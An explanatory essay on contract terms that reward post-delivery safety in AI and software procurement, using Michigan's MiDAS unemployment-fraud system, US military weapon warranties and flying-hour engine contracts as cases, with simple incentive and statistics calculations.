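# Contracts and payments that reward safety after an AI system is delivered

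## What buyers pay for, and why a learning system can fail after acceptance

A contract for a machine, a building or a piece of software must set when the buyer pays and what the vendor still owes afterwards. Payment usually depends on acceptance, the buyer's formal decision that what the vendor delivered meets the contract. Under one-time acceptance, the buyer tests the system once, at delivery, and then pays in full. Under continuous assurance, the buyer measures the system throughout its use, and payment or renewal depends on the results. Many contracts fall between the two because the vendor can still lose money after delivery, for example if the buyer holds back part of the payment or the vendor has promised free repairs. The behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) system can change in use, so buyers need to know which of these terms make a vendor look for faults and fix them.

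### Michigan's unemployment system

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) shows how much harm a fault can do after a buyer accepts a system. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used it to find fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefits. The Detroit Free Press, in *Judge* (2021), put the price at $47 million. Robert Charette, in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*, gives the sum spent as $44.4 million over 26 months, and adds that the agency launched MiDAS on time and under budget and soon proclaimed it a huge success. Between October 2013 and September 2015, MiDAS decided 40,195 fraud cases with no human involvement. A later review found that 85 percent of those decisions were wrong, or more than 34,000 false accusations. Staff had some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44 percent of those decisions were wrong.

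MiDAS ran on fixed decision rules, or "logic trees", which the agency supplied and controlled. Under one rule, claimants who failed to answer a questionnaire within 10 or 14 days were treated as having committed fraud. MiDAS was not a learning system, and in its 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The vendor, FAST Enterprises, signed a contract on 29 August 2011 to configure its off-the-shelf package for almost everything the agency did and to produce templates for notices to claimants.

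After launch, FAST provided support and maintenance under a documented "contractual warranty", which the District Court described in 2022 as keeping the system doing "what it's expected to do". Such a warranty offers weak protection when the buyer's expectation is itself wrong. The agency had been treating silence as fraud before it worked with FAST, so software that correctly applied that rule could ruin a claimant without obviously breaching the warranty.

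The buyer didn't have much reason to complain either. According to Charette, the agency's revenue from fraud cases and fines rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year, and the agency defended MiDAS against internal warnings. The agency switched off the automatic decisions in August 2015. After the scandal, the state kept extending FAST's contract a year at a time, once for $4.28 million, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021). Bridge Detroit's *He took down Michigan’s unemployment system. Now, he’s struggling to fix it* put the state's total payments to FAST since 2011 at more than $51 million.

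### The payment terms

Suppose a county agrees to pay $1 million for a system that screens benefit claims. It could require a holdback (called a withhold in some sectors), a part of the price that the buyer keeps until the vendor meets a stated condition. The county might keep $100,000 for a year and release it only if fewer than 2 percent of the system's decisions prove wrong. Because the county already has the money, the vendor must show that payment is due.

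Under a warranty, the vendor already has the buyer's money but promises to repair, replace or compensate if the product fails to meet stated terms within a stated period. If the system starts to misread a new wage form in month ten of a two-year warranty, and retraining costs $60,000, the vendor pays, provided the county notices in time and can show that the warranty covers the fault.

A performance bond is a promise by a third party, the surety, to pay or to complete the work if the vendor does not perform. If the vendor abandons the contract and leaves the county with a $400,000 bill for a replacement, the surety pays up to the limit of the bond and can then recover its loss from the vendor. Ordinary insurers do not normally recover losses from their own customers. A surety that expects to recover money from the vendor also has a reason to inspect the vendor's finances before it signs.

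Under outcome-based payment, the buyer pays for a measured result, regardless of what the vendor delivered or how long the work took. If the buyer pays $2 for each correct decision and the system makes 500,000 decisions a year, the vendor earns $1 million when all of them are correct and $950,000 when 5 percent turn out to be wrong.

Service credits are usually smaller. They reduce the buyer's bill when service falls below an agreed level. For example, if the monthly fee is $20,000, a 10 percent credit for too many outages costs the vendor $2,000.

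Renewal puts a vendor's future profit at stake only if the buyer can switch. A vendor that makes a profit of $80,000 a year on a one-year contract with a county loses that much each year if the county goes elsewhere. Michigan was close to having no alternative. Steve Gray, who led the state's unemployment agency until 2020, acknowledged to Bridge Michigan that the state was not well placed to replace FAST before the contract then in force expired.

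A time-and-materials contract creates the opposite incentive from all of these, because it pays the vendor for labour and parts, including those used on repairs. At $150 an hour, a fault that takes 400 hours to fix brings in $60,000, the same amount the vendor would have lost under the warranty.

### Why one test proves little

One demanding test at delivery can be enough for a product that never changes and works in steady conditions. A buyer might prefer such a test because terms that reward safety after delivery take effort to write and more effort to enforce. But a learning system's performance can change after delivery because of new conditions, new data or an update, which is called drift.

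A change in conditions can make a system less useful even if its code stays the same. Suppose a fraud detector catches 90 percent of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones. If 100 of every 1,000 claims are fraudulent, it raises 90 true alarms and 45 false ones, so a third of its alarms are false. If only 20 of every 1,000 are fraudulent, it raises 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so nearly three quarters are false. Other changes lower the detection rate itself, such as when people learn to evade the detector or when a hospital's mix of patients shifts, as it did for Epic's sepsis prediction model during the COVID-19 pandemic.

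Updates cause a different problem, because an acceptance test covers only the version the buyer tested. Bridge Michigan reported that Michigan asked FAST for more than 150 program changes during the pandemic, some of them to the fraud programs. The state knew about those changes, but a vendor that runs its model on its own servers can alter it without telling the buyer, for instance by substituting a cheaper one. Retraining that improves a model on one kind of case can also make it worse on another.

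Even if nothing changes, the test may be too small. Say a system fails in a share p of cases, independently of one another. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that a clean run leaves standing at 95 percent confidence is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this "rule of three" familiar to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

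After 300 clean trials, the buyer still cannot exclude a failure rate just under 1 percent. Across the 62,784 fraud decisions in Michigan's review, that rate would have meant about 620 wrong ones. A system that fails once in 200 cases has a 22 percent chance of passing all 300 trials. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, the buyer needs about 30,000 clean trials, and a single failure among them raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials. These figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred claims from one office in one week may provide much less information than 300 independent trials, and a material update to the system pushes the count of relevant trials back towards zero.

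In Michigan, though, a small sample would have been enough. Checking ten randomly chosen automatic accusations against the facts would almost certainly have revealed the fault, because at an error rate of 85 percent, the chance that all ten would be right is about six in a billion.

### When a vendor gains by fixing a fault

Economists call the underlying difficulty moral hazard: the vendor may save effort because the buyer cannot observe it. A short calculation shows when contract terms overcome it. Let p₀ be the probability that the system fails if the vendor does nothing, and p₁ the lower probability if the vendor spends c on a fix. Let d be the probability that someone detects a failure and attributes it to the vendor, and M the money at risk, meaning what the vendor loses when that happens. Doing nothing costs the vendor p₀ × d × M on average. Fixing costs c + p₁ × d × M. The vendor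 gains by fixing if

c < (p₀ − p₁) × d × M.

Suppose a fix costs the vendor $30,000 and cuts the probability of failure from 30 to 10 percent. The buyer would detect and attribute four failures in five, and the vendor has $250,000 at risk. The fix reduces the vendor's expected loss by 0.20 × 0.80 × $250,000, or $40,000, so the vendor makes the repair. If the buyer would detect and attribute only two failures in five, the reduction falls to $20,000 and the vendor leaves the fault alone. The buyer would then have to raise the vendor's money at risk above $375,000 to make the repair worthwhile.

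None of this depends on how much harm a failure would cause. If a failure would cost the county and its residents $2 million, the fix is worth up to $400,000 to them, but the vendor will spend at most $40,000 on it. The two amounts are equal only when d × M equals the harm, and few vendors would sign a contract on those terms.

Buyers often neglect detection, which deserves as much attention as the sums. The Michigan Office of the Auditor General, in *IT Contracting* (2026), sampled 24 of the state's computing contracts and found that managers had not completed 156 of the 287 monitoring reports it expected. The responsible department, which partially agreed with the finding, could not tell whether those vendors were meeting expectations. Monitoring plans often did not explain how anyone would check quality before the state paid. If those reports were the only way to detect a failure, d could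 not exceed about 0.46 on average, and the $30,000 repair would not be financially worthwhile for the vendor, even if the warranty required it.

Even when a buyer detects a failure, it may be unable to show that the vendor was responsible. Appeals revealed thousands of MiDAS errors, but the agency set the rules, FAST wrote the code, and their staff worked side by side. In this calculation, a buyer that detects every failure but can attribute only half of them to the vendor is no better off than one that misses half.

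### How good incentives go wrong

More money at risk does not always buy more safety. In Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, an agent (here, the vendor) divides its efforts t among several tasks at a private cost C(t), and the efforts bring the principal (the buyer) a benefit B(t). The buyer sees only noisy signals of effort. It pays a fixed sum plus a rate on each signal, with the rates collected in a list α. The best such contract maximises

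B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα,

given that the agent will choose the efforts that suit it under those rates. Here r is the agent's aversion to risk and Σ describes the noise, so the last term is the cost of making the agent's income depend on luck.

Suppose now that the agent's burden depends only on the total attention it gives its tasks. A higher reward for one task then draws attention away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a buyer has less reason to reward any one activity when performance in the competing activities is harder to measure, and that a flat fee can be the best contract even when the buyer can measure some of the work well. Their example is teachers who drop whatever the tests leave out when their pay depends on test scores. Similarly, a vendor that loses money for outages but not for wrong decisions has reason to assign its engineers to outages at the expense of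 decision quality.

Michigan's arrangements emphasized on-time delivery. The state hired a consulting company, CSG Government Solutions, for "independent oversight" of metrics "critical for on-time delivery", and the system was delivered on schedule. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests two alternatives to a bigger penalty. A buyer can restrict what the vendor may do, for example by forbidding unannounced updates. It can also split the work, so that one party earns incentive pay for what is easy to measure while another, perhaps an outside evaluator on a flat fee, handles the rest.

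The buyer can also cause failures. *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (Cooper and Ross, 1985) models sales in which a product's failure depends on both the seller's quality and the buyer's care, and neither side can observe the other's effort. Full compensation would leave the buyer with no reason to take care, so the warranty in the model covers only part of the loss. A county that enters outdated wage records or ignores the system's warnings can make a sound product fail. CSG had recommended that an examiner review the decisions MiDAS proposed, but the agency let the software issue them automatically. Making FAST pay for every wrong accusation would have made it pay for the consequences of the agency's choice too.

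A penalty can also discourage the vendor from searching for faults. This is arguably the most serious of these problems for AI, since the vendor is often the party best able to test the model. Suppose a system has a 30 percent chance of containing a hidden fault, which is certain to cause a failure unless the vendor repairs it. The vendor again has $250,000 at risk, and a failure has a 40 percent chance of being detected. A vendor that does not search expects to lose $30,000. If the contract requires the vendor to report any fault it finds and forfeit the money when it does, a vendor that searches thoroughly expects to lose $75,000, plus the cost of searching. The vendor therefore expects to save at least $45,000 by not searching. Matthews and Postlewaite found a related effect in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), where a duty to disclose test results can lead a seller not to test.

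A contract can reverse this by waiving the penalty for faults that the vendor finds, reports and repairs within, say, 30 days. If searching costs $5,000 and a repair costs $30,000, a vendor that searches expects to spend $14,000, less than half of what it would expect to spend if it didn't search. The buyer gives up some compensation to learn about the fault.

### Warranties as signals of quality

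A warranty can also help buyers judge a product before the sale. Grossman argues in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) that a promise to pay for failures costs little for a seller whose product rarely fails, so buyers can infer quality from the promise and will suspect a seller who offers none.

A warranty that pays $500,000 on failure costs a vendor $25,000 on average if its system fails with probability 5 percent, and $200,000 if the probability is 40 percent. If buyers will pay $100,000 more for a system with the warranty, only the more reliable vendor gains by offering it. This assumes that buyers detect every failure. If they detect only 40 percent, the less reliable vendor's expected cost falls to $80,000, so it gains by offering the warranty too, and buyers can no longer use the warranty to tell the two vendors apart. The signal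 also depends on vendors knowing their own failure rates, which is doubtful for a learning system about to enter new conditions, and on their having the money to pay. A start-up with no money can offer the warranty however often its system fails, because it could not pay the claims.

### When the contract is silent

In the United States, a merchant who sells goods implicitly promises that they are fit for their ordinary purpose under Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted. Courts have often applied this rule to packaged software, but they have been more hesitant to apply it to software that customers use over the internet. Sellers can usually avoid the promise, because section 2-316 permits conspicuous disclaimers and sales "as is". Section 2-719 also lets the parties limit the buyer's remedy to repair or refund, within limits that courts enforce. Vendors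 of business software commonly add a cap on liability, often equal to the previous twelve months' fees. A county paying $20,000 a month could then recover at most $240,000, however large the harm.

European rules will soon become stricter for some kinds of harm. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), leaves warranty claims to national law and gives injured people a separate claim against the manufacturer. They must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but need not prove negligence, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. Software counts as a product even when customers reach it through the cloud, and the European Union treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it covers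 products that reach the market or enter service after that date.

The directive makes manufacturers liable for some defects that arise after the buyer has accepted the product. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates, or from a failure to supply updates needed for safety. Product Law Perspective (2026), a law blog, wrongly ties these exceptions to a different defence, that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. Under Article 7, a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after sale is one of the factors in judging whether it is defective. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable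 when that behaviour causes harm. Manufacturers cannot limit or exclude this liability by contract (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

However, the directive protects only individuals, and only against death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. A company or public body that bought a bad system cannot use the directive to recover its own losses, and purely financial harm is not covered. Patti Jo Cahoo, a plaintiff in the Michigan case, faced a demand for $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties. Under the new European rules, such a demand would not by itself give her a claim.

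Cahoo and her fellow claimants instead sued FAST and CSG under a federal civil-rights statute, which was possible because the District Court treated the companies as arms of the state. The last four plaintiffs settled for $180,000, and both companies denied fault, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. That is about 0.4 percent of the $47 million price. The state paid much more, settling with about 3,000 people for $20 million, according to Carr (2024), *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. A court approved that settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency switched off the automatic decisions.

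## Mandatory warranties on US weapon systems

Between 1985 and 1997, Congress required the US military to get a warranty on nearly every major weapon it bought. Reports in the 1970s and 1980s had described weapons that broke down too often, were poorly made or could not carry out their missions. Congress expected contractors to build more reliable weapons if they had to pay for the failures.

### What contractors had to guarantee

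Congress passed the first version of the law in December 1983 and replaced it within a year, after contractors and the Department of Defense attacked it as unworkable. The replacement, 10 U.S.C. 2403, took effect in January 1985 and covered production contracts for any weapon system that cost more than $100,000 per unit or more than $10 million in total. The prime contractor, the company that signs directly with the government, had to guarantee that the weapon would conform to the contract's design and manufacturing requirements, be free of defects in materials and workmanship at delivery, and meet its "essential performance requirements". These might include an engine's thrust or the average time between breakdowns.

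If a weapon did not meet the terms of its warranty, the contractor had to correct the fault at no extra cost to the government or reimburse the government for correcting it. Procurement officers could negotiate the length of the warranty, exclude some failures and cap the contractor's liability. They could also request a waiver if a warranty would cost more than it was worth, but only an assistant secretary or someone more senior could grant the waiver.

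Without a warranty, acceptance ended most of the contractor's obligations. The main exceptions were fraud, gross mistakes and latent defects, meaning defects that existed at delivery but would have been missed by a reasonable inspection. *Warranty Handbook* (Balaban, Tom and Harrison, 1986), a guide for military programme managers, uses tyres to show how hard a latent defect can be to prove. A new truck tyre that bursts after a few miles was probably defective from the start, but it is much harder to tell when a tyre on a carrier aircraft bursts in a hard landing after months of use. Under a warranty that covers every failure, the buyer only has to show that the tyre burst.

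Kuenne, Richanbach and colleagues (1987), in *Warranties in Weapon System Procurement*, distinguish three functions of a warranty. The assurance function ensures that the buyer gets what the contract describes. The insurance function moves the cost of later failures from the buyer to the seller, and the incentive function gives the seller a financial reason to make failures less frequent. The law's supporters in Congress wanted all three but seldom distinguished them. In the 13 contracts that Kuenne and colleagues studied closely, assurance was the dominant function and incentives were rare.

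### What the government received

Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), reviewed the programme repeatedly. GAO's *DOD Warranties* (1987) examined 97 contracts with warranties under the new laws. DOD guidance called for an analysis of whether each warranty was worth its cost, but the services had done an adequate one for only nine contracts, whose warranties cost $64 million in total. They had done none for another 52, whose warranties cost $180 million. The warranties in the remaining 36 had either no separate price or no final price.

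A warranty could be required even when analysis showed that it would cost more than it saved. The Army calculated that a $21 million warranty on its Patriot air-defence missiles would cost more than the repairs it covered, and asked for a waiver. An acting assistant secretary refused. The Army then negotiated the price down to $7 million, raised the contractor's target profit to compensate for the added risk, and concluded that the warranty was now cost-effective.

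Two years later, GAO's *DOD Warranties* (1989) reported that the services still had no fully effective system for administering warranties. None of the offices GAO visited had checked whether an expired warranty had been worth its cost.

The fullest review was GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (1996), which covered 38 contracts from 1984 to 1994. GAO chose the weapons by contract value and type, so they were not a random sample. The military services had assessed the results of only three of the 38 warranties, and 24 had no separate price. GAO could find both a price and a record of claims for just eight contracts, which covered four weapons. On those, the government paid $94 million for warranties and received about $5 million in repairs and payments, or $1 of direct benefit for every $19 spent.

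| Warranties | Price | Value of claims | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-15E fighter (2 contracts) | $12.0 million | $0.4 million | 3 cents |
| F-16 fighter (2 contracts) | $43.0 million | $3.9 million | 9 cents |
| C-17 transport aircraft (3 contracts) | $37.5 million | $0.7 million | 2 cents |
| Multiple Launch Rocket System (1 contract) | $1.6 million | $0.1 million | 8 cents |
| 36 expired Army missile warranties (separate Army study, 1992) | $27.9 million | $12.5 million | 45 cents |

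The ratio of 1 to 19 is only approximate, because the F-16 office never collected final figures for its larger warranty. A 1991 study had projected that claims could eventually reach $9.9 million, compared with the $2.8 million that GAO counted. With the higher figure, the government would have received $1 for about every $8 it spent. The Army's missile warranties had a better return than that, but they also lost money. GAO's estimate that the services spent $271 million a year on warranties is even rougher, because it applies the average warranty price in the contracts GAO reviewed, 0.87 percent of contract value, to DOD's contracts for 1992 to 1995. None of these figures include the government's own costs of negotiating and administering the warranties, which would lower the return.

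### Why contractors had little reason to improve their weapons

A contractor estimated how often the weapon would fail and what the repairs would cost, and included that amount in its price. It usually faced no direct competition on price, so it could add a generous margin. In 1992 a senior Air Force contracting official complained that some contractors would not offer reasonable prices even when past claims supported much lower ones.

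A contractor that charges for expected repairs can still have an incentive to prevent failures, because once the price is fixed, it gains from every repair it avoids. But it gains only if the failure would otherwise have led to a successful claim, and few failures did. An Army study found that the Tank-Automotive Command, which buys the Army's vehicles, had filed 537 of a possible 8,567 claims on 21 contracts, or about 6 percent. Air Force inspectors estimated that mechanics reported only 15 to 20 percent of failures on the forms that many Air Force warranties relied on.

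Suppose a better design would prevent 1,000 failures that cost $3,000 each to repair. The redesign would save $3 million for whoever pays for the repairs. But if only 6 percent of failures lead to warranty claims, it would save the contractor $180,000, and a contractor that cares only about the warranty will reject any redesign that costs more than that.

Claims went unfiled even though mechanics could see that a part had broken. Their job was to get the vehicle or aircraft working again quickly, and a warranty claim could require them to set the broken part aside until somebody decided who should repair it. They also moved good parts from one machine to another to keep as many as possible in service, which could void the warranty. The claims they did file were often incomplete. GAO sampled 100 claims on transmissions for the Bradley fighting vehicle and found that the contractor had rejected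 46 because they contained too little information. Airlines may not do much better, even though they have a stronger commercial reason to claim. Zycher and Peters (2002), in *Analytics of Third-Party Claim Recovery for Military Aircraft Engine Warranties*, cite trade literature suggesting that airlines find and file only about 30 percent of the claims their contracts allow.

The Tank-Automotive Command tried to avoid the paperwork by switching to "systemic" warranties, which cover only defects that recur across a fleet. The government then had to prove that a defect was recurring. The official in charge of the command's cost analyses told GAO that the command had never won such a claim and put the chance of anyone filing one at zero.

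The government lost money on warranties partly because it filed few claims, but the F-15E warranty was also priced too high. The government paid $12 million to cover 72 aircraft. The programme office identified 260 possible claims, and the contractor accepted 134, worth about $3,000 each. Had it accepted all 260, the government would have recovered only $780,000. Even if those 260 were just 15 percent of the real failures, repairing every failure would have been worth about $5.2 million, less than half the price. The government would have needed about 56 warranty repairs per aircraft to break even.

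Some warranties put almost no money at risk because their terms were so easy to meet. One F-16 warranty guaranteed 85 percent availability, though both sides knew the aircraft had already achieved 91 percent. GAO called it "a warranty in name only". Under a 1987 warranty on the Multiple Launch Rocket System, the government itself repaired the first four failures on each launcher, but recorded only about one claim per launcher. Kuenne and colleagues found that liability caps were generally so low compared with profit margins that they cancelled the incentive. Procurement officers had often agreed to low caps to reduce the price.

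The warranties also failed as insurance, because DOD was usually a weapon's only customer. An insurer pools risk across many buyers, each of whom pays a little to avoid a large loss. DOD instead paid the whole expected cost of repairs, plus whatever the contractor charged for bearing the risk. Its budget was large enough that it could have borne that risk itself for less. It also couldn't count on a contractor to cover a catastrophic loss. Between 1959 and 1993 the department gave contractors more than $4.3 billion, in 1996 dollars, to help them recover from losses, and GAO expected it to release a major supplier from a warranty that threatened to bankrupt the company.

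The contractor kept whatever the government did not claim, which came to $11.6 million on the F-15E. A contractor could therefore increase its profit by preventing failures or by contesting claims, and contesting them was often easier. Some programme officials said contractors repaired faults faster under a warranty, but others said they routinely disputed claims.

The services kept buying these warranties because getting a waiver was harder than buying a warranty. The F-16 office spent 11 months seeking one waiver and another eight months seeking a second, and got neither. Only 21 waiver requests from the whole department had reached an assistant secretary since 1985.

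### Failures that a warranty might have prevented

GAO's ratio has a serious weakness as a test of the law because it counts repairs and payments but not the failures a warranty prevented. A warranty that led a contractor to build a perfect aircraft would produce no claims and look like a total waste. The eight warranties with full data could have been good value if they had prevented at least $89 million worth of failures.

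GAO looked for evidence that warranties had helped to improve reliability in 20 weapon systems and found none. Most programme officials told GAO that warranties had led to no improvements, or only to marginal ones that nobody could measure. The F-15's warranty manager said that the contractor was not designing or building the aircraft any differently. The Army's 1992 study called it "extremely unlikely" that contractors had made any hardware improvements under warranty that they would not have made anyway.

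This evidence is weaker than the financial data. Many of the officials disliked the law, and DOD had sought its repeal since 1992. According to the Army study, no model existed for measuring a warranty's effect on reliability, and the services had hardly tried to assess results. Nobody compared similar weapons with and without a mandatory warranty. Still, GAO's conclusion is probably right for most of these contracts. A contractor that expects to pay for only a small share of failures, or has already met the standard it promises to meet, seems to have little reason to change its engineering because of the warranty.

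### Reliability improvement warranties

The military already had a warranty designed to change engineering decisions, called the reliability improvement warranty. The Air Force tried it out from 1974, mostly on aircraft electronics. *An Evaluation of the Perceived Effectiveness of Reliability Improvement Warranties* (Parkinson and Schoolcraft, 1983) describes how it worked. The contractor agreed, for a price fixed in advance, to repair or replace every covered unit that failed during a period of several years. When a unit failed, the user drew a replacement from stock and sent the broken one back to the contractor. The contractor could also propose design changes at no cost to the government, and it kept whatever it saved on repairs.

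Suppose a fleet of navigation sets runs for H hours and fails on average once every m hours, so that there are about H/m failures. If each repair costs r and building sets with reliability m costs K(m), the contractor's total cost is

K(m) + rH/m.

Without the second term, the contractor does best by building the cheapest set that meets the minimum standard. With it, the contractor gains by improving reliability until the next improvement would cost more than the repairs it saves. If a fleet runs for one million hours and each repair costs $3,000, raising m from 500 to 1,000 hours prevents 1,000 failures. The contractor saves the full $3 million, compared with about $190,000 under a warranty with the tank command's filing rate. A maker paid by the flying hour has a similar reason to avoid repairs.

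Returning every broken unit for repair largely solved the claims problem and showed the contractor what was going wrong. Warranty length also mattered, because a contractor will not pay for a redesign if the warranty expires before the savings arrive. The guidelines for reliability improvement warranties recommended three to five years. Among the mandatory warranties that GAO reviewed in 1987, 47 percent lasted a year or less, and 72 percent did not specify whether the contractor might have to redesign a faulty part.

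The best-known success was the AN/ARN-118 TACAN, a radio set that tells a pilot the distance and bearing to a beacon. The Air Force signed the contract in 1975 and paid $12.5 million for the warranty. This was between 4 and 5 percent of the equipment's price for each year of cover, far more than a typical mandatory warranty cost. The contractor guaranteed an average of 500 hours between failures in the first year, rising to 800 hours in the last two. If the sets missed a target, the contractor had to repair or replace sets until they met it, and lend the Air Force spares in the meantime. According to Kuenne and colleagues, the sets averaged more than 1,000 hours between failures.

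They list results for 13 such contracts, 12 of which beat their targets. The exception was for an Air Force gyroscope from 1969. This was apparently the F-111 unit whose reliability fell during the warranty, and Parkinson and Schoolcraft could not establish why. A later warranty on a standard navigation unit for the A-10 and F-16 cost 26.6 percent of the unit's price over five years, but it also missed its targets, and the contractor had to supply extra spares.

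A system can beat its target for reasons other than its warranty. Gandara and Rich (1977), in *Reliability Improvement Warranties for Military Procurement*, judged the results of the completed programmes inconclusive and doubted that the military's trial, with its varied contracts and poor controls, would be conclusive either. The time between failures of one Navy radar transponder rose from about 500 hours to 2,025 under warranty, but its makers had already begun to replace the old components that caused most of the early breakdowns.

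A Navy gyroscope provides a better test, because the Navy had both warranted and unwarranted units. Over three years, the average time between failures rose from 400 to 520 hours for units under a 1967 warranty, and to 442 hours for the others. If both groups started at 400 hours, about a third of the gain would have happened without the warranty. The warranty would then account for at most about 78 hours, unless design changes made under it also improved the unwarranted units. Gandara and Rich accepted that the warranty contributed, but thought the contractor would have continued its design and testing work without it. They also calculated that the warranty cost slightly more than it saved in repairs, although fewer spare parts and better readiness probably made up the difference.

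Some contracts paid extra for better reliability as well as penalising failure. One, for an aircraft navigation and attack system, set a target that rose as the fleet gained experience. After t flying hours, the cumulative average time between failures was supposed to reach

32.801 × t^0.2.

The target at 50,000 flying hours was 286 hours. If the system came within 10 percent of that, the contractor received the standard payment for repairs. Outside that range, the payment rose or fell with reliability, up to 150 percent of the standard amount if the system averaged 429 hours and down to 50 percent if it averaged 143. The contractor therefore earned more from a more reliable system and had fewer repairs to make.

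These contracts suited equipment that was easy to ship, hard for users to tamper with and likely to fail at a predictable rate. Gandara and Rich advised against them where the amount of use was very uncertain. An AI vendor that runs its own model could redesign it as freely as the TACAN contractor could redesign its radio, but wrong decisions would not be sent back to the vendor the way broken radios were sent back to the contractor. A similar warranty for AI would therefore need regular checks on a sample of decisions, and probably a new price if the system's use changed sharply.

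*Warranties for Weapons* (Stucker and Smith, 1987) found that successful warranties written before the mandate tended to have specific, easily measured objectives, explicit incentives and remedies, clear duties for the government and reasonable prices. Many warranties written after it did not adequately state their objectives or what would happen if the contractor missed them. The mandate may also have discouraged better contracts. Some procurement staff told Kuenne and colleagues that they were unsure whether an incentive contract would satisfy the law.

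### Repeal

A DOD advisory panel recommended repealing the warranty law, 10 U.S.C. 2403, in 1993, but Congress only loosened the reporting rules the following year. After GAO recommended repeal in 1996, DOD said it "strongly supports" repeal. DOD also agreed to remind the services to analyse costs and assess results but, according to GAO, still saw no need to price warranties separately. Congress repealed the law in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which was enacted on 18 November 1997. Programme managers were then free to decide whether a warranty was worth its price.

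## Aircraft engines paid for by the flying hour

In the early 2000s Rolls-Royce, the British engine maker, sold airlines two kinds of maintenance contract. Under a time-and-materials contract, the airline paid each time an engine went into the workshop. Under the other, which Rolls-Royce markets as Power by the Hour, the airline paid a set rate for every hour its engines flew, and Rolls-Royce bore the cost of maintaining them. The hourly contract works much like a reliability improvement warranty, because the maker keeps whatever it saves on repairs, but the airline pays as it flies instead of in advance.

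Suppose a fleet flies 250,000 hours a year and its engines need a workshop visit every 2,500 hours, which comes to 100 visits a year. Each visit costs the engine maker $700,000. The airline pays either $1 million per visit or $400 per flying hour, so the maker's profit is $30 million a year under either contract. If the engines run 25 percent longer between visits, they need only 80 visits a year.

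| Contract | Visits a year | Revenue | Cost of visits | Maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and materials | 100 | $100 million | $70 million | $30 million |
| Time and materials | 80 | $80 million | $56 million | $24 million |
| Flying hour | 100 | $100 million | $70 million | $30 million |
| Flying hour | 80 | $100 million | $56 million | $44 million |

If the improvement costs $10 million a year, the maker gains $4 million by making it under the hourly contract and loses $16 million under time and materials. An airline on time and materials would save $20 million in bills, so it could pay for the improvement itself, but it would have to know what engineering work to ask for. Most suppliers preferred time and materials because it was more lucrative, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Putting Performance-based Contracting to the Test*.

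### Whether the engines lasted longer

*Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) compared the two contracts using an engine maker's maintenance records. A July 2009 draft of the paper names the company as Rolls-Royce, which helped fund the research. The draft covers July 2002 to July 2007 and leaves out four engine models that airlines had only under hourly contracts. The remaining sample has 763 engines of five models, belonging to 62 customers. Mechanics removed these engines from aircraft for repair or maintenance 1,076 times. About 79 percent of the engines were on hourly contracts.

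The draft measures reliability by the average number of flying hours between removals. If an engine had flown 4,000 hours by July 2002, and mechanics removed it at 7,000 hours and again at 10,500, its score would be (10,500 − 4,000) / 2, or 3,250 hours. The starting figure was usually an estimate based on the assumption that the airline used the engine at a steady rate. Removals for scheduled checks also count, so a maker that inspects its engines more often could score worse even if fewer of them fail.

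Hourly contracts at first seemed to shorten the time between engine removals. Engines on hourly contracts averaged 3,369 hours between removals, compared with 3,712 for engines on time and materials. An ordinary regression that adjusted for each engine's model and age still found a gap of 255 hours.

But the airlines had chosen their contracts. An airline that expected to work its engines hard had more reason to want a fixed hourly price, just as heavy drivers have more reason to buy an extended car warranty. The hourly group could therefore have contained more engines that were going to need early repairs under any contract. (Under some other outcome-based contracts the vendor does the choosing, as when clinics paid by results pick easier patients.)

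Guajardo and colleagues dealt with this by modelling the choice of contract as well as the reliability of the engine:

y = xβ + δz + ε

z = 1 if wγ + u > 0, and 0 otherwise.

In the first equation, y is an engine's hours between removals, x describes its model and age, z is 1 if the engine is on an hourly contract, and δ is the effect of the contract. The second equation predicts the airline's choice from w, which contains the engine's model and the size of the airline's fleet. ε covers everything else that affects reliability, and u covers everything else that affects the choice. If airlines with hard-worked engines tend to choose hourly contracts, ε and u are negatively correlated, and a simple comparison makes the contract look worse than it is because it includes wear that the airline caused. The two-stage model estimates that correlation and corrects for it.

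The correlation was −0.455, and the sign of the result reversed. In the draft's main estimate, the hourly contract added 790 hours between removals, about 23 percent of the sample average. Other versions of the model gave between 391 and 887 hours, and the draft summarised the gain as 10 to 25 percent. The abstract of the published 2012 article gives 25 to 40 percent. The published range is the one to cite, but the large change between the draft and the article suggests that the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

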